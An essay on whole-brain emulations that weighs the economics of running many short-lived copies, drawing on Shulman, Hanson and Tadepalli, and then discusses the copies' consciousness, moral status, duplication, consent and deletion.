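The value of λ greatly affects how many copies an owner would want to run. Suppose one copy produces research worth $100 an hour, N copies together produce research worth $100 × N^λ an hour, and each copy costs $2 an hour to run. The most profitable number of copies is then (50λ)^(1/(1 − λ)), which is about 18 at the lower value of λ and about two million at the higher.

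Neither value was measured on copies. Some things would make copies better than the human average. When a country doubles its research spending, some of the money may go on higher salaries or less able recruits, while an owner can add another copy of its best researcher at the same price. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour, which fits this explanation. One firm can also divide up its research so that no two copies try the same thing, which rival laboratories cannot do. But copies of one person who are left to choose will tend to choose alike, because they share the same favourite methods and hunches about where to look.

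### One mind's blind spots

That likeness also weakens checking. Suppose the accountant misses ten errors in every hundred. Eight involve a deduction that she has misunderstood for years, and the other two are slips. If c is the share of errors that no copy of her would catch, and q is the chance that a copy misses any other error, then N copies checking the same books miss a share:

c + (1 − c)q^N

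Here c is 8% and q is about 2%. A second copy catches nearly all the slips, so together they miss just over eight errors in a hundred. A thousand copies still miss eight. Replacing the second copy with a less careful accountant, who misses twenty errors in a hundred but whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, would cut the number to two.

Similarity between copies also reduces the benefit of keeping only the best of many attempts. If a share ρ of the variance in results comes from factors common to all the copies, the best attempt's lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.9, the best of a hundred attempts is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 when ρ is 0.

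Yudkowsky raised the possibility that clever emulations who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane "in the same way". Hanson expects successful teams to combine a variety of thinking styles and sources of information. An owner could get that variety by scanning more people or training copies differently, but would lose some of the savings from training only one mind.

Copies of one person also all lack whatever skills that person lacks. Tadepalli (2026) criticises growth models that simply add up research effort in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks that only humans can do.

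Applied to emulations, the model limits what even an unlimited number of copies can add. If the copies can do a share α of the tasks, and the human staff all move to the rest, research can go at most this many times faster than the staff could manage alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, copies who can do half the tasks can multiply output by at most 5.9, and copies who can do nine-tenths of them can multiply it by at most 366. If extra work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another at all, σ would be 0, and copies who can do nine-tenths of the tasks could multiply output by at most 10, as under Amdahl's law. An owner can avoid this limit by scanning someone who has the missing skill, if such a person exists and the owner can reach them.

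### What the other copies learned

Hanson's main objection to Shulman's scheme, in his reply on Overcoming Bias, is that an organisation may innovate much less if one central emulation lives on and everyone else is a short-lived copy of it. Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds into one that has all the adaptations. The emulation with the best average performance across many tasks may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

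An owner can avoid part of the loss by letting one copy live on and keep learning, and starting each week's short-lived copies from her latest rested state. The firm then gets both her improvement and the gain from relays. If she gets 1% better each week, her improvement alone would take about 146 weeks, or nearly three years, to match the 4.3-fold gain from fresh copies that never improve.

It still loses what the other copies learned. If a thousand copies of the accountant spend the week with different clients, together they see a thousand times as many strange invoices as she does alone. They can leave notes, but somebody has to read them, and notes are a poor way to pass on a knack for spotting fraud. According to *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) explored how separate minds might be joined, which they called "mind coalescence". Joining minds would answer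 Hanson's objection, but it requires a way to combine the changes in two brains, which the ability to copy a brain does not provide.

Hanson does not object to short-lived copies as such, since he expects them to do most of the work in his own scenario. He expects workers with similar tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and workers with very different tasks to be copies of other emulations. A large accounting firm might keep one long-lived copy for tax, another for payroll and a third for fraud. Each would need its own training, and its loyalties could change, which regular resets would have prevented. It also could not keep learning for ever. Hanson thinks emulated minds become inflexible with experience and have useful careers of perhaps a century of their own time, or about five weeks at a thousand times human speed.

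### Shulman's growth model

Copies that do accounts raise output once. Copies that improve the emulation software can also increase the number of copies, because better software runs more of them on the same machines. Shulman modelled this feedback in 2008, in the first of the two guest posts on brain emulation that followed *Emulations Go Foom* in the collected debate. He used three quantities:

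- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in the researcher-years that people and copies have spent on improving emulations.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Knowledge grows at the rate h × e, and e rises with s. Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run, so any short-run change in the growth rate depends on how much e rises. The table shows a project that starts with 1,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers.

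| Effect on e each time knowledge doubles | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Rises 1.4 times | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years |
| Rises 2 times | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years |
| Rises 2.8 times | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years |

Knowledge doubles at a steady pace only in the third row. In the fourth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite knowledge after two years, so it must stop applying before then.

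In Shulman's equation, ten times the hardware divides every figure in the table by ten, but progress that was slowing down still slows down. Extra hardware could be enough to win a race against a rival, but it cannot make progress accelerate if each software improvement adds too little to e. This effect is weaker than the one Shulman claimed. He argued that ten times the hardware would turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion, and that much less hardware would make progress very slow.

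The equation also leaves out duplicated research. Suppose knowledge grows at the rate (h × e)^λ. If λ = 0.75, e has to rise by a factor of 2.5 each time knowledge doubles to keep the pace steady. If λ = 0.2, it has to rise by a factor of 32, and ten times the hardware speeds up research only 1.6 times.

Tadepalli derives an equivalent condition for AI systems that do AI research. It is one of two conditions that must both hold for progress to keep accelerating. This one is met if the value is above 1, and the estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. These figures don't apply directly to emulation software, but they show how uncertain the answer can remain even when researchers have real systems to measure.

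Hanson expected that emulations could easily be made several orders of magnitude more efficient, but that further gains would be hard to find. In Shulman's terms, e would rise steeply and then level off. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and thought that anyone who could do so could also make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates allow for this, because the levels of detail that most participants in their workshop favoured differ by a factor of ten million in the processing they need. But the project could remove unnecessary detail only once.

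### Whether cheap copies give a lasting lead

Hanson also objected to Shulman's argument that the first project with cheap copies could do research more cheaply than anyone else. He replied that the real cost of using something is what its owner could have earned by renting it out. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run and customers would pay $60 for it, using it for an hour of research costs the project $60 in lost income, the same amount a rival would pay to rent it. He added that if supplying yourself at cost were a large advantage, companies would merge into conglomerates to get it, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

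Shulman answered that the project would not rent out its copies, because it would then lose control of the technology. Hanson's objection is weaker against a firm that keeps its workforce secret, because such a firm can sell only as much work as it can explain. Beyond that, another hour of a copy's time may earn very little, so using the hour for research would cost the firm not much more than the $2 for hardware.

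James Miller argued that a rival with a worse design could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to be profitable in the long run, even though it would earn less from each dollar it spent. The leader would then have no financial advantage. Shulman accepted this only where lenders could rely on the courts and where asking for a loan wouldn't prompt the government to seize the technology. He also pointed out that a project that succeeded completely might become too powerful for its creditors to collect from. The leader would also keep its technical lead, since a rival with unlimited credit would still have to find out how to make its copies cheap.

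Renting could also give a group more hardware for a short time. In his own post, Miller imagined a group with $300 million that rents off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer. He estimated that if it needed only a thousand hours, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of machines. In Shulman's model, ten times the hardware for about six weeks would do as much research as a $300 million computer would in nearly fourteen months. A secret firm that did this would have to run its copies on someone else's machines.

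## Whether an emulation has moral status

Whether a copy feels anything makes no difference to its output or running cost, but it may affect what the owner owes the copy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the standard definition: something has moral status if it, or its interests, matter morally to some degree for its own sake. A server has no moral status, so someone who smashes one wrongs only the people who own or use it. The accountant had moral status before the scan killed her, and the question is whether her copy has it too.

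### What a copy shares with its original

People say the accountant has moral status because she can feel pain, she knows that she exists, she makes plans and acts on reasons, and other people care about her. Her copy does whatever her brain would do, so it remembers, plans, argues and asks to go home. Because it does these things through the same internal causes, a sceptic can't dismiss its words as mimicry. A good emulation would satisfy both the philosophers who think anything with the right responses has a mind and those who also require the right internal organisation.

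The main doubt is whether an emulation would feel anything, or have what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. It might act as if it had toothache without feeling any pain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that a complete physical description of a mouse doesn't seem to tell us what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything at all. No existing instrument could settle the question for a mouse or an emulation. Nobody can explain how neurons produce experience, and Chalmers knows of no difference in principle that would let neurons produce it but prevent silicon from doing so. He therefore thinks we should assume by default that both can.

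### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers supports this default with a thought experiment. Applied to the accountant, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose engineers can build a device that responds to every input exactly as one of her neurons would.
2. They replace a single neuron with such a device. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before and says she feels the same.
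3. They continue until no neurons are left. At every stage she behaves just as she would have done without the surgery.
4. Her consciousness must have vanished at one particular stage, faded over many stages, or lasted to the end.
5. If it vanished at one stage, a single neuron made the difference between full experience and none. The engineers could also have replaced that neuron in smaller pieces, and then one tiny piece would have made the difference.
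6. If it faded, she spent part of the process with much poorer experience, perhaps seeing only in black and white. Yet she still sorted red tomatoes from green ones and sincerely said that nothing had changed.
7. Both of these are hard to believe, so her consciousness probably lasted to the end.

The final system contains no living tissue, but it has the same organisation as her brain. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on organisation, and that a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would therefore be conscious. He believes consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but his argument doesn't depend on that belief. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* takes a sharply different view of what consciousness is but finds the thought experiment equally persuasive.

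Step 6 is the easiest to resist. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some people with brain damage deny that they are blind. But those patients also bump into furniture, which reveals their mistake, and the accountant would be mistaken even though every part of her brain worked properly. Anyone who thinks a person could be that wrong about her own experience with a properly working brain will reject the step, and nothing the accountant says or does could prove them wrong.

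In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues for another possibility, that there can be less of an experience without the experience itself becoming any poorer. The accountant might go on seeing every colour while the amount of her seeing decreased. Chalmers replies that the information in her experience must still either shrink gradually, which is fading, or drop to nothing when the amount reaches zero, which is sudden disappearance.

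A more practical weakness is that Chalmers assumes perfect replacements. A firm's model of the accountant would be approximate, and the firm would stop improving it once the model could do her job. The argument gives less reason to believe that a rough model is conscious than that an exact one is. If experience depends on finer chemical detail than the firm simulates, a copy might do its job well and feel nothing. But the errors could also distort feeling without removing it, and a badly made copy might suffer more than the accountant ever did.

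### Whether the material matters in itself

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Bostrom and Shulman restate this principle. Under it, a copy that feels would not count for less merely because it is made of silicon. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* states that deliberate design does not "undermine, reduce, or alter" a being's status, so an owner can't claim special rights over a copy for having made it.

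The principle about material rules out prejudice against silicon, much as a similar principle rules out prejudice about skin colour. It cannot show that emulations are conscious, because it applies only to beings that already have the same experience.

Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so a pet may have a stronger claim than a wild animal with the same abilities. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human being has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because that person could so easily have had typical human ones. Neither exception helps the owner much. Warren thinks certain mental capacities are enough for moral status even without relationships, so a copy that nobody outside knows about would keep whatever status its capacities gave it. On Kagan's view, a copy with ordinary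 human abilities doesn't need the extra status.

Equal status doesn't require equal treatment in everything. Bostrom and Shulman allow that a government might limit the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, since otherwise anyone could win an election by making enough copies of a supporter. That would be a reason to deny the accountant's copies a vote, but not to let their owner hurt them.

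### Brains, programs and hardware

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass questions under the door, and he follows the rules to return answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He also considered a man working a system of water pipes whose connections match those of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that there would be no understanding there either. Searle held that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and that simulating a brain doesn't reproduce those powers, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

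The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is only one part of a brain, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole understands nothing. Chalmers also answers the comparison with a storm by arguing that although a simulated rainstorm is not wet, a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation. So we can't tell whether an emulation is conscious from the fact that it is a simulation unless we know whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Chalmers uses the neuron-replacement argument to decide that question. Searle's supporters would have to say at which step the accountant stops being conscious, or accept that her consciousness could disappear without her or anyone else noticing.

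Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. In this theory, a physical system's consciousness depends on how much its parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. An artificial brain with the right physical connections could therefore be highly conscious. But an ordinary computer has much the same circuits whatever program it runs, so supporters of the theory conclude that an emulation on one would have almost no consciousness, however well it matched the brain. They can accept that the accountant stays conscious while engineers replace her neurons with chips, and still deny that her copy in a data centre is conscious.

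If they are right, an owner could choose hardware on which copies feel nothing. The owner could even move a copy from brain-like chips to an ordinary server while the copy was complaining of a toothache. The copy would stop feeling the pain but would finish its sentence without noticing any change.

Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory, roughly because they think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why we talk about consciousness and how our beliefs about it are connected to it. The copy and the accountant say "my tooth hurts" because of the same internal processing, so if only one of them is in pain, the pain seems to do little to explain the words. A supporter of the theory can answer that the accountant's pain is the brain process, so it does help cause what she says. This answer is coherent, but it implies that the copy is overwhelmingly and falsely convinced that it is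 in pain.

### Aaronson on what nobody can copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, starts from the physical question of whether anyone can scan, copy and predict a human brain without destroying it. Under quantum mechanics, no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum events affect what people do, an outsider might be unable even to give reliable odds on a person's next choice. Aaronson calls this strong unpredictability "Knightian freedom" and tends to think that free will requires it. He considers it an open scientific question whether human beings have it.

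Aaronson connects this with morality by proposing that something anyone can perfectly copy and restore may have a different status from something that exists only once. An emulation is a file, so it can be copied and restored this way. Feeding it random numbers wouldn't change its status, because he counts a computer with a random-number generator as predictable in the relevant sense. On this view, the accountant might have had something that no copy of her could have, even if the two behaved alike in every test.

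The proposal bears more on what a copy loses by deletion than on what it suffers while running. If the owner hurts a copy all afternoon and then restores it from the morning's file, the restored copy remembers nothing, but the suffering still happened. Similarly, if a harmless scanner could record a living person well enough to restore her later, nobody would think it acceptable to beat her after the scan. A defender could reply that such a scanner would prove that human beings had always been copyable, but then the proposal would no longer separate them from emulations. Aaronson claims only that his picture is sensible and open to refutation, and he remains sceptical of it himself.

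### Caplan's shredded paper

In Caplan's scenario, owners profit by threatening their copies with pain, but he doubts that the copies would be conscious. If he is right, he writes, they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". But paper doesn't work harder when threatened, as the copies in his scenario do. Readers of his post noticed this difficulty. Dan Hill asked which part of the mind a firm would leave out to avoid consciousness. Jan Mikkelsen argued that if torture can reveal how much a copy is able to do, it is reasonable to think of the copy as conscious.

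Caplan can avoid outright contradiction by distinguishing two meanings of pain. Functional pain is a state, caused by real or simulated injury, that makes a mind wince, plead, remember and do almost anything to make it stop. Felt pain is the experience of being in that state. An emulation would have functional pain because it does what the original's brain does, and functional pain is enough for threats to work. So Caplan's economic argument is consistent with copies that feel nothing.

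That separation is not evidence that the feeling is absent. We infer other people's pain from their behaviour and from how similar their brains are to ours. A copy would behave the same way, and its internal organisation would match. Caplan would need a theory of why the remaining difference, the material or hardware, matters, and in the post he states his view without arguing for one. A copy would also be certain that it was in pain, and it would reach that certainty the same way Caplan does when he stubs his toe.

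Caplan had earlier complained on Econlib that Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind while tacitly assuming that emulations are "just as human as you or me". This is a fair criticism of Hanson's focus on emulations at the expense of biological people. But Hanson's economic forecasts, like Caplan's, require only that emulations behave like people.

An owner might wrong the copies even if they feel nothing. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses the moral status of a computer mind that is intelligent and self-aware but has no phenomenal consciousness. The usual accounts of moral status are little help, because they start from healthy adult humans, who have both self-consciousness and feeling. If only pleasure and suffering matter, such a mind has no moral status, but it might have a great deal if it matters whether a rational being gets what it wants or can refuse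 what others demand of it. On the second view, forcing the accountant's copy to work would wrong it even if it felt nothing, because it wants the threats to stop and can explain why.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that programs that mimic suffering without consciousness or any capacity for welfare could acceptably play suffering characters in entertainment. An unfeeling emulation differs somewhat from such a program because its whole behaviour would be organised around ending its pain, whereas a simulated actor can scream without wanting anything to stop. Caplan therefore has to defend both the claim that emulations feel nothing and the claim that only feeling matters.

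Caplan also predicts that most people will have little sympathy for emulations. Chalmers expects the opposite once people have friends and relatives whose brains are partly artificial and who behave as they always did. But that depends on gradual brain replacement coming first. If the first emulations are instead made by slicing up dead brains, and a firm hides them, people won't have such friends and relatives to change their minds.

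### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers conducted among professional philosophers, found no majority theory of consciousness. About 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what they do, not on what they are made of. About 22% favoured dualism and 13% the view that mental states are brain states. A philosopher's choice among these theories doesn't always show whether they think emulations would be conscious. Chalmers, for example, is a dualist and expects that they would be. Asked which things are conscious, about 39% of respondents included at least some future AI systems, and about 3% included those that existed then.

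The 2020 survey also asked what happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. About 54% answered death and 28% survival. This question is about identity, so a philosopher could answer "death" and still believe that a new, fully conscious person had appeared. Comparing these answers with those about a machine that duplicates a body is more useful, because that duplicate is biological. For that question, about 40% answered death and 35% survival. Some of the difference probably reflects doubt about whether software can have a mind.

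It would be hard to look at those results and be 99% sure either that emulations would feel or that they wouldn't. But the share of votes for a view isn't the probability that it's true, and many of these philosophers don't specialise in consciousness.

### Acting under doubt

Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed a rule for this situation in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Researchers are likely to emulate animals before people, and they won't know whether an emulated mouse can suffer. He recommends assuming that an emulation may have whatever mental properties its original has, and treating it accordingly. Extended to the accountant, the rule gives her copies the same protection she had.

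A comparison of expected harms shows why someone might adopt such a rule without believing that emulations are conscious. Suppose a society would spend $500 to spare a human being an hour of severe pain. Suppose also that a firm can inflict such an hour on a copy to frighten the others, and gains $40 in extra work from doing so. (These figures are invented, and some people will object to pricing pain at all.)

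| The firm's choice | Cost if the copy feels | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at a 20% chance of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the copy | $500 | $0 | $100 |
| Leave it alone | $40 | $40 | $40 |

At a 20% chance, punishing the copy is the worse choice, since the break-even point is 40/500, or 8%. At a 1% chance, the expected cost of punishment is only $5, so the comparison would permit it, while Sandberg's rule would still forbid it. His rule is simpler and harder to abuse, because an owner with money at stake can find reasons to put the chance at 1%. But if emulations turn out to feel nothing, a laboratory that follows his rule might give up valuable medical research on emulated brains for no benefit.

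The more serious objection is that copies could outweigh patients by number even if they are very unlikely to feel anything. Suppose a public fund can spare either a thousand hospital patients or ten million copies an hour of severe pain. If there is one chance in a thousand that copies feel anything, the expected number of copies helped is 10,000, which favours helping the copies. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that the fund would achieve nothing. Either all the copies can feel or none can, so having more of them doesn't reduce that risk. Anyone with enough hardware could also divert the fund to copies by making more of them. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) treats easy reproduction as one of several ways in which digital minds could come to have extreme moral claims. Sandberg's rule makes the problem worse, because it would count all ten million copies in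 full.

One response is to ignore chances below some threshold, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and a 20% chance would probably be above it anyway. A better response is to ask which decisions depend on the number of copies. In the table, doubling the number of copies the firm punishes doubles both the expected pain and the firm's gain, so the break-even chance is 8% for one copy or ten million. The number of copies outweighs everything else only when copies compete with other beings for a fixed sum. Then it seems reasonable to want stronger evidence before abandoning the patients. An owner who hurts copies for profit could stop without having to choose between two groups in need.

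### Whether identical copies suffer separately

All of this assumes that ten million copies would suffer ten million times as much as one. Few people would deny this for copies that lead different lives, but it is less clear for exact duplicates. An owner could start a thousand copies from one saved state, put each in an identical simulated room and give each the same string of random numbers. On reliable hardware, they would all think the same thoughts at the same time. If they were in pain, there might be a thousand pains or only one.

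Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication. Under Unification, someone who made a second copy of a brain in agony would add no agony to the world. Whether pricking your finger created a new pain would depend on what had happened elsewhere, even in distant galaxies. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely given the cosmological evidence, every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Every possible pain would then already exist, and nobody could create a new one.

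He also argues that Unification would make measurements much weaker evidence. Cosmologists measure the background radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get 3.1 degrees through a rare error. We trust 2.7 because far more observers see the true value than a wrong one. Under Unification, identical observations would merge, so the rare errors would count as much as the common correct readings.

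On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) dismissed the moral argument as "wishful thinking". He has a point, since a conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true. He also thought that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories would still be more common than others. But Bostrom doesn't rely on morality alone. He also argues that it would be very odd for a brain to stop producing experience because a matching brain, with no causal connection to it, had already been through the same states.

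Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise, first by drawing an imaginary line along it, then by inserting insulation, and finally by pulling the halves apart. The line changes nothing, and the last step only moves two machines that already work independently. So the second mind must begin when the insulation goes in, because after that each half could respond differently if its inputs differed. Engineers sometimes run a calculation on duplicate circuits to catch errors. Bostrom thinks there is still one stream of experience if the signals rejoin after each small component, but a second begins if a large enough part of the computer runs separately for long enough. An owner who runs a copy on duplicate circuits to make it more reliable might therefore double its pain.

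The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is less sure that each duplicate counts separately. He notes that one could regard any computer as several parallel ones by subdividing its wires, and so he doubts that running a mind once differs sharply from running it many times. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter.

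Kent's main example is a woman called Alice, who is dying at 21. Programmers can emulate the rest of her life N times, or emulate one life each for N different people. All the lives are good, and none affects the outside world. "Replication futility" is the intuition that repeating Alice's life adds nothing to the value of running it once. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker intuition that the repeats are worth less than the lives of N different people. Kent finds it hard to dismiss at least the weaker one. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems less interesting to him than one with a billion different people, and it seems unfair to give all the lives to Alice and none to the others. He thinks it makes no difference whether the repeats run at the same time or one after another.

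These intuitions concern good lives and don't apply well to pain. A thousand identical hours of agony may be less interesting than a thousand different ones, but being uninteresting isn't what makes agony bad. Fairness also suggests the opposite, since making Alice bear every painful hour seems worse than spreading the hours among different people.

The accountant's copies have different clients and soon stop being identical, so Unification by itself would hardly ever apply to them. But Kent argues that small differences shouldn't matter much. If a second identical life adds nothing, then a second life in which one patch of colour briefly looks slightly different can add very little. An owner might use this argument to discount the suffering of a thousand frightened accountants, saying they are nearly identical because only their ledgers vary. However, different ledgers, worries and conversations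 are much larger differences than a patch of colour, and Kent gives no measure of where the discount should end. He warns that people could misuse any such measure to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests treating any two human beings alive today as infinitely far apart.

According to Bostrom and Shulman, running a computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience, so a copy's pain should be measured by the time the copy experiences, however fast it runs.

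Doubt about Duplication excuses the owner less than it seems to. If a thousand exact duplicates each go through an hour of pain, someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that their pains are separate, rather than a single pain, should expect a total of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 hours. If that person also thinks there is only a 20% chance that emulations feel anything, the expected total falls to about 20 hours.

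## Consent, deletion and the wrongs done to a copy

If the accountant's copy has the same moral status that she had, its owner needs a justification for making it work, just as anyone would need one for making a human being work under guard. When an adult can decide for herself, the usual justification is that she agreed. But the original agrees or refuses before the scan, the copy agrees or refuses once it is running, and their answers can differ.

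### When nobody agreed

A firm might scan the accountant by force, or steal an emulation of her from someone else's computer. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A forced scan also kills the original, so the firm commits murder before it runs any copy.

A copy could still have a complaint against an owner who points out that it would never have run if nobody had wanted its work. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this kind of defence by imagining a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living and it would otherwise never have existed, yet almost everyone thinks the couple did something wrong. Parents may have children even though nobody consents to being created, but this gives them no right to sell a child's labour.

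Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss the related defence that enough pleasure could make up for the harm. They borrow Eric Schwitzgebel's answer that backing a large pay rise for a colleague doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose, even if she gained more from the rise than she loses by the punch. They add that generosity to one person cannot repair a wrong to another. If the owner deletes a frightened copy and treats its replacement well, the deleted copy gains nothing, unless the two somehow count as one person.

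### A scan for one purpose and work for another

Suppose the accountant agreed to a scan for medical research, or in the hope of living on, and the firm uses the file for bookkeeping. People who pay to have their brains preserved after death run this risk. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that such a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about their interests, and point out that this is more alarming for someone who believes the emulation really would be them. Someone who agrees to be revived hasn't agreed to forced work, just as a patient who agrees to an operation hasn't agreed to work for the surgeon afterwards.

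qntm's short story *Lena* (2021), written as an encyclopedia article from the future, illustrates this case in detail. The title alludes to a model's photograph, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image without asking her.

In the story, a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo volunteers for a harmless scan in 2031, which becomes the first emulation of a human being to run reliably. At first he controls who may use it, but copies spread without his permission. He goes to court and loses, and the file becomes a standard tool for research and routine work. Most later emulations wake in terror, because their originals knew what happens to emulations. Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew this, so his copies wake up cheerful and eager to help. Operators find that a copy cooperates best when told that the year is 2033. An earlier year makes it suspicious of how good the simulation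 is, and a much later one leads it to ask awkward questions about what has happened since.

Each copy of Acevedo agrees to help, but its agreement justifies very little. The operators lead the copy to believe it is taking part in an early experiment because copies that believe this agree, while those that know the truth panic.

The man whose brain was scanned eventually wants every copy deleted. The story's courts wronged him by letting strangers use the scan. But if the copies are people, he has no more right to order their deaths than to sell their labour. His refusal is a reason not to start new copies, but those already running need a say in whether they are deleted.

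### Agreeing before the copy exists

The owner's appeal to consent is strongest if the accountant read the contract, understood that each copy would work from nine until six and then be deleted, and signed it. Even then, a copy could start at nine, remember signing, and refuse to work.

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. Before copying itself, an emulation accepts that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to run. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully. He is describing emulations that have property rights, which he thinks they would need partly to stop other emulations from enslaving them. An owner who used the argument to defend forced labour would be taking it much further than Hanson does.

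Even so, the argument is serious. The firm can consult the accountant in advance, whereas nobody can consult a child about being born. She knows what her copies will object to, because they will have her memories and tastes. She also has a reason to read the contract carefully, since she may expect to wake up as one of the copies.

But she may not know what she is agreeing to. Suppose she is already an emulation and has agreed five hundred times to make a copy for one day's work. She remembers going home on each of those days, but she doesn't remember being any of the copies, because their memories were deleted with them. If some of them changed their minds at the end, she would not know it from her own experience. Her consent is poorly informed unless the firm shows her something like recordings of how the copies reacted.

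### Mill and the right to change one's mind

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should generally let adults make their own bargains. He made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and this choice would end that freedom for good. Robert Nozick disagreed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that a free system would allow such a sale.

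Mill's exception depends on the sale being permanent. A human accountant who signs away nine hours is free again at six, but a copy deleted at six is never free. So we can't tell whether the exception covers short-lived copies until we know whether a copy's nine hours are part of a longer life or its whole life.

His doubts extended beyond slavery. He thought people should almost always be able to withdraw from an agreement, except perhaps where only money is at stake. Modern practice is similar. If an employee walks out, English and American courts may make her pay damages, but they will not normally order her back to work. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, says that participants may withdraw at any time without reprisal. Soldiers are an exception, and a surgeon can't decently leave halfway through an operation. But other people's safety depends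 on soldiers and surgeons, while it is seldom at risk when a tax return is late.

A copy also can't leave unless it has somewhere else to run. A right to refuse is almost useless if the owner deletes every copy that refuses. To make the right real, the owner would have to let the copy move to other hardware, perhaps under an employer who would pay its $2 an hour, or store it until someone offered it a place.

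### Whether a promise binds the copies

The owner may say that the copy should keep its word. Whether the promise is the copy's own depends on what links the copy to the woman who signed. Parfit, whose account of survival Shulman uses, distinguishes psychological continuity from connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention. A woman of seventy who remembers little of what she did at twenty, and wants almost nothing she wanted then, is continuous with her younger self but only weakly connected to her.

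Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit suggested that a commitment may bind someone less if they are only weakly connected to the person who made it. On this view, a promise binds a new copy about as firmly as it bound the accountant on the day she signed. It would bind a copy that has lived for thirty years much less, and a copy running at a thousand times human speed lives thirty years in eleven days. So the owner's appeal to the promise is most convincing when the copies are short-lived.

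In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit also gives an example that an owner might cite. A young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and she promises not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she gave her word to the young man and that the older one can't release her. The owner might likewise claim to be keeping faith with the woman who signed. But the nobleman was giving away property for the sake of an ideal, and his wife gains nothing by refusing him, whereas the owner profits from holding the copy to the bargain.

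Copying raises a problem that ageing doesn't, because several people may be bound by one promise. Suppose the accountant owes a firm 100 hours of work in return for a loan. If the firm starts two copies and each inherits the whole debt, it receives 200 hours for one loan. The copies should therefore share the debt. A promise to keep a client's secret is different, because the client gets what she was promised only if every copy keeps quiet. Whether each copy is bound by the whole promise therefore depends on what the accountant promised. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might have collective rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did years earlier.

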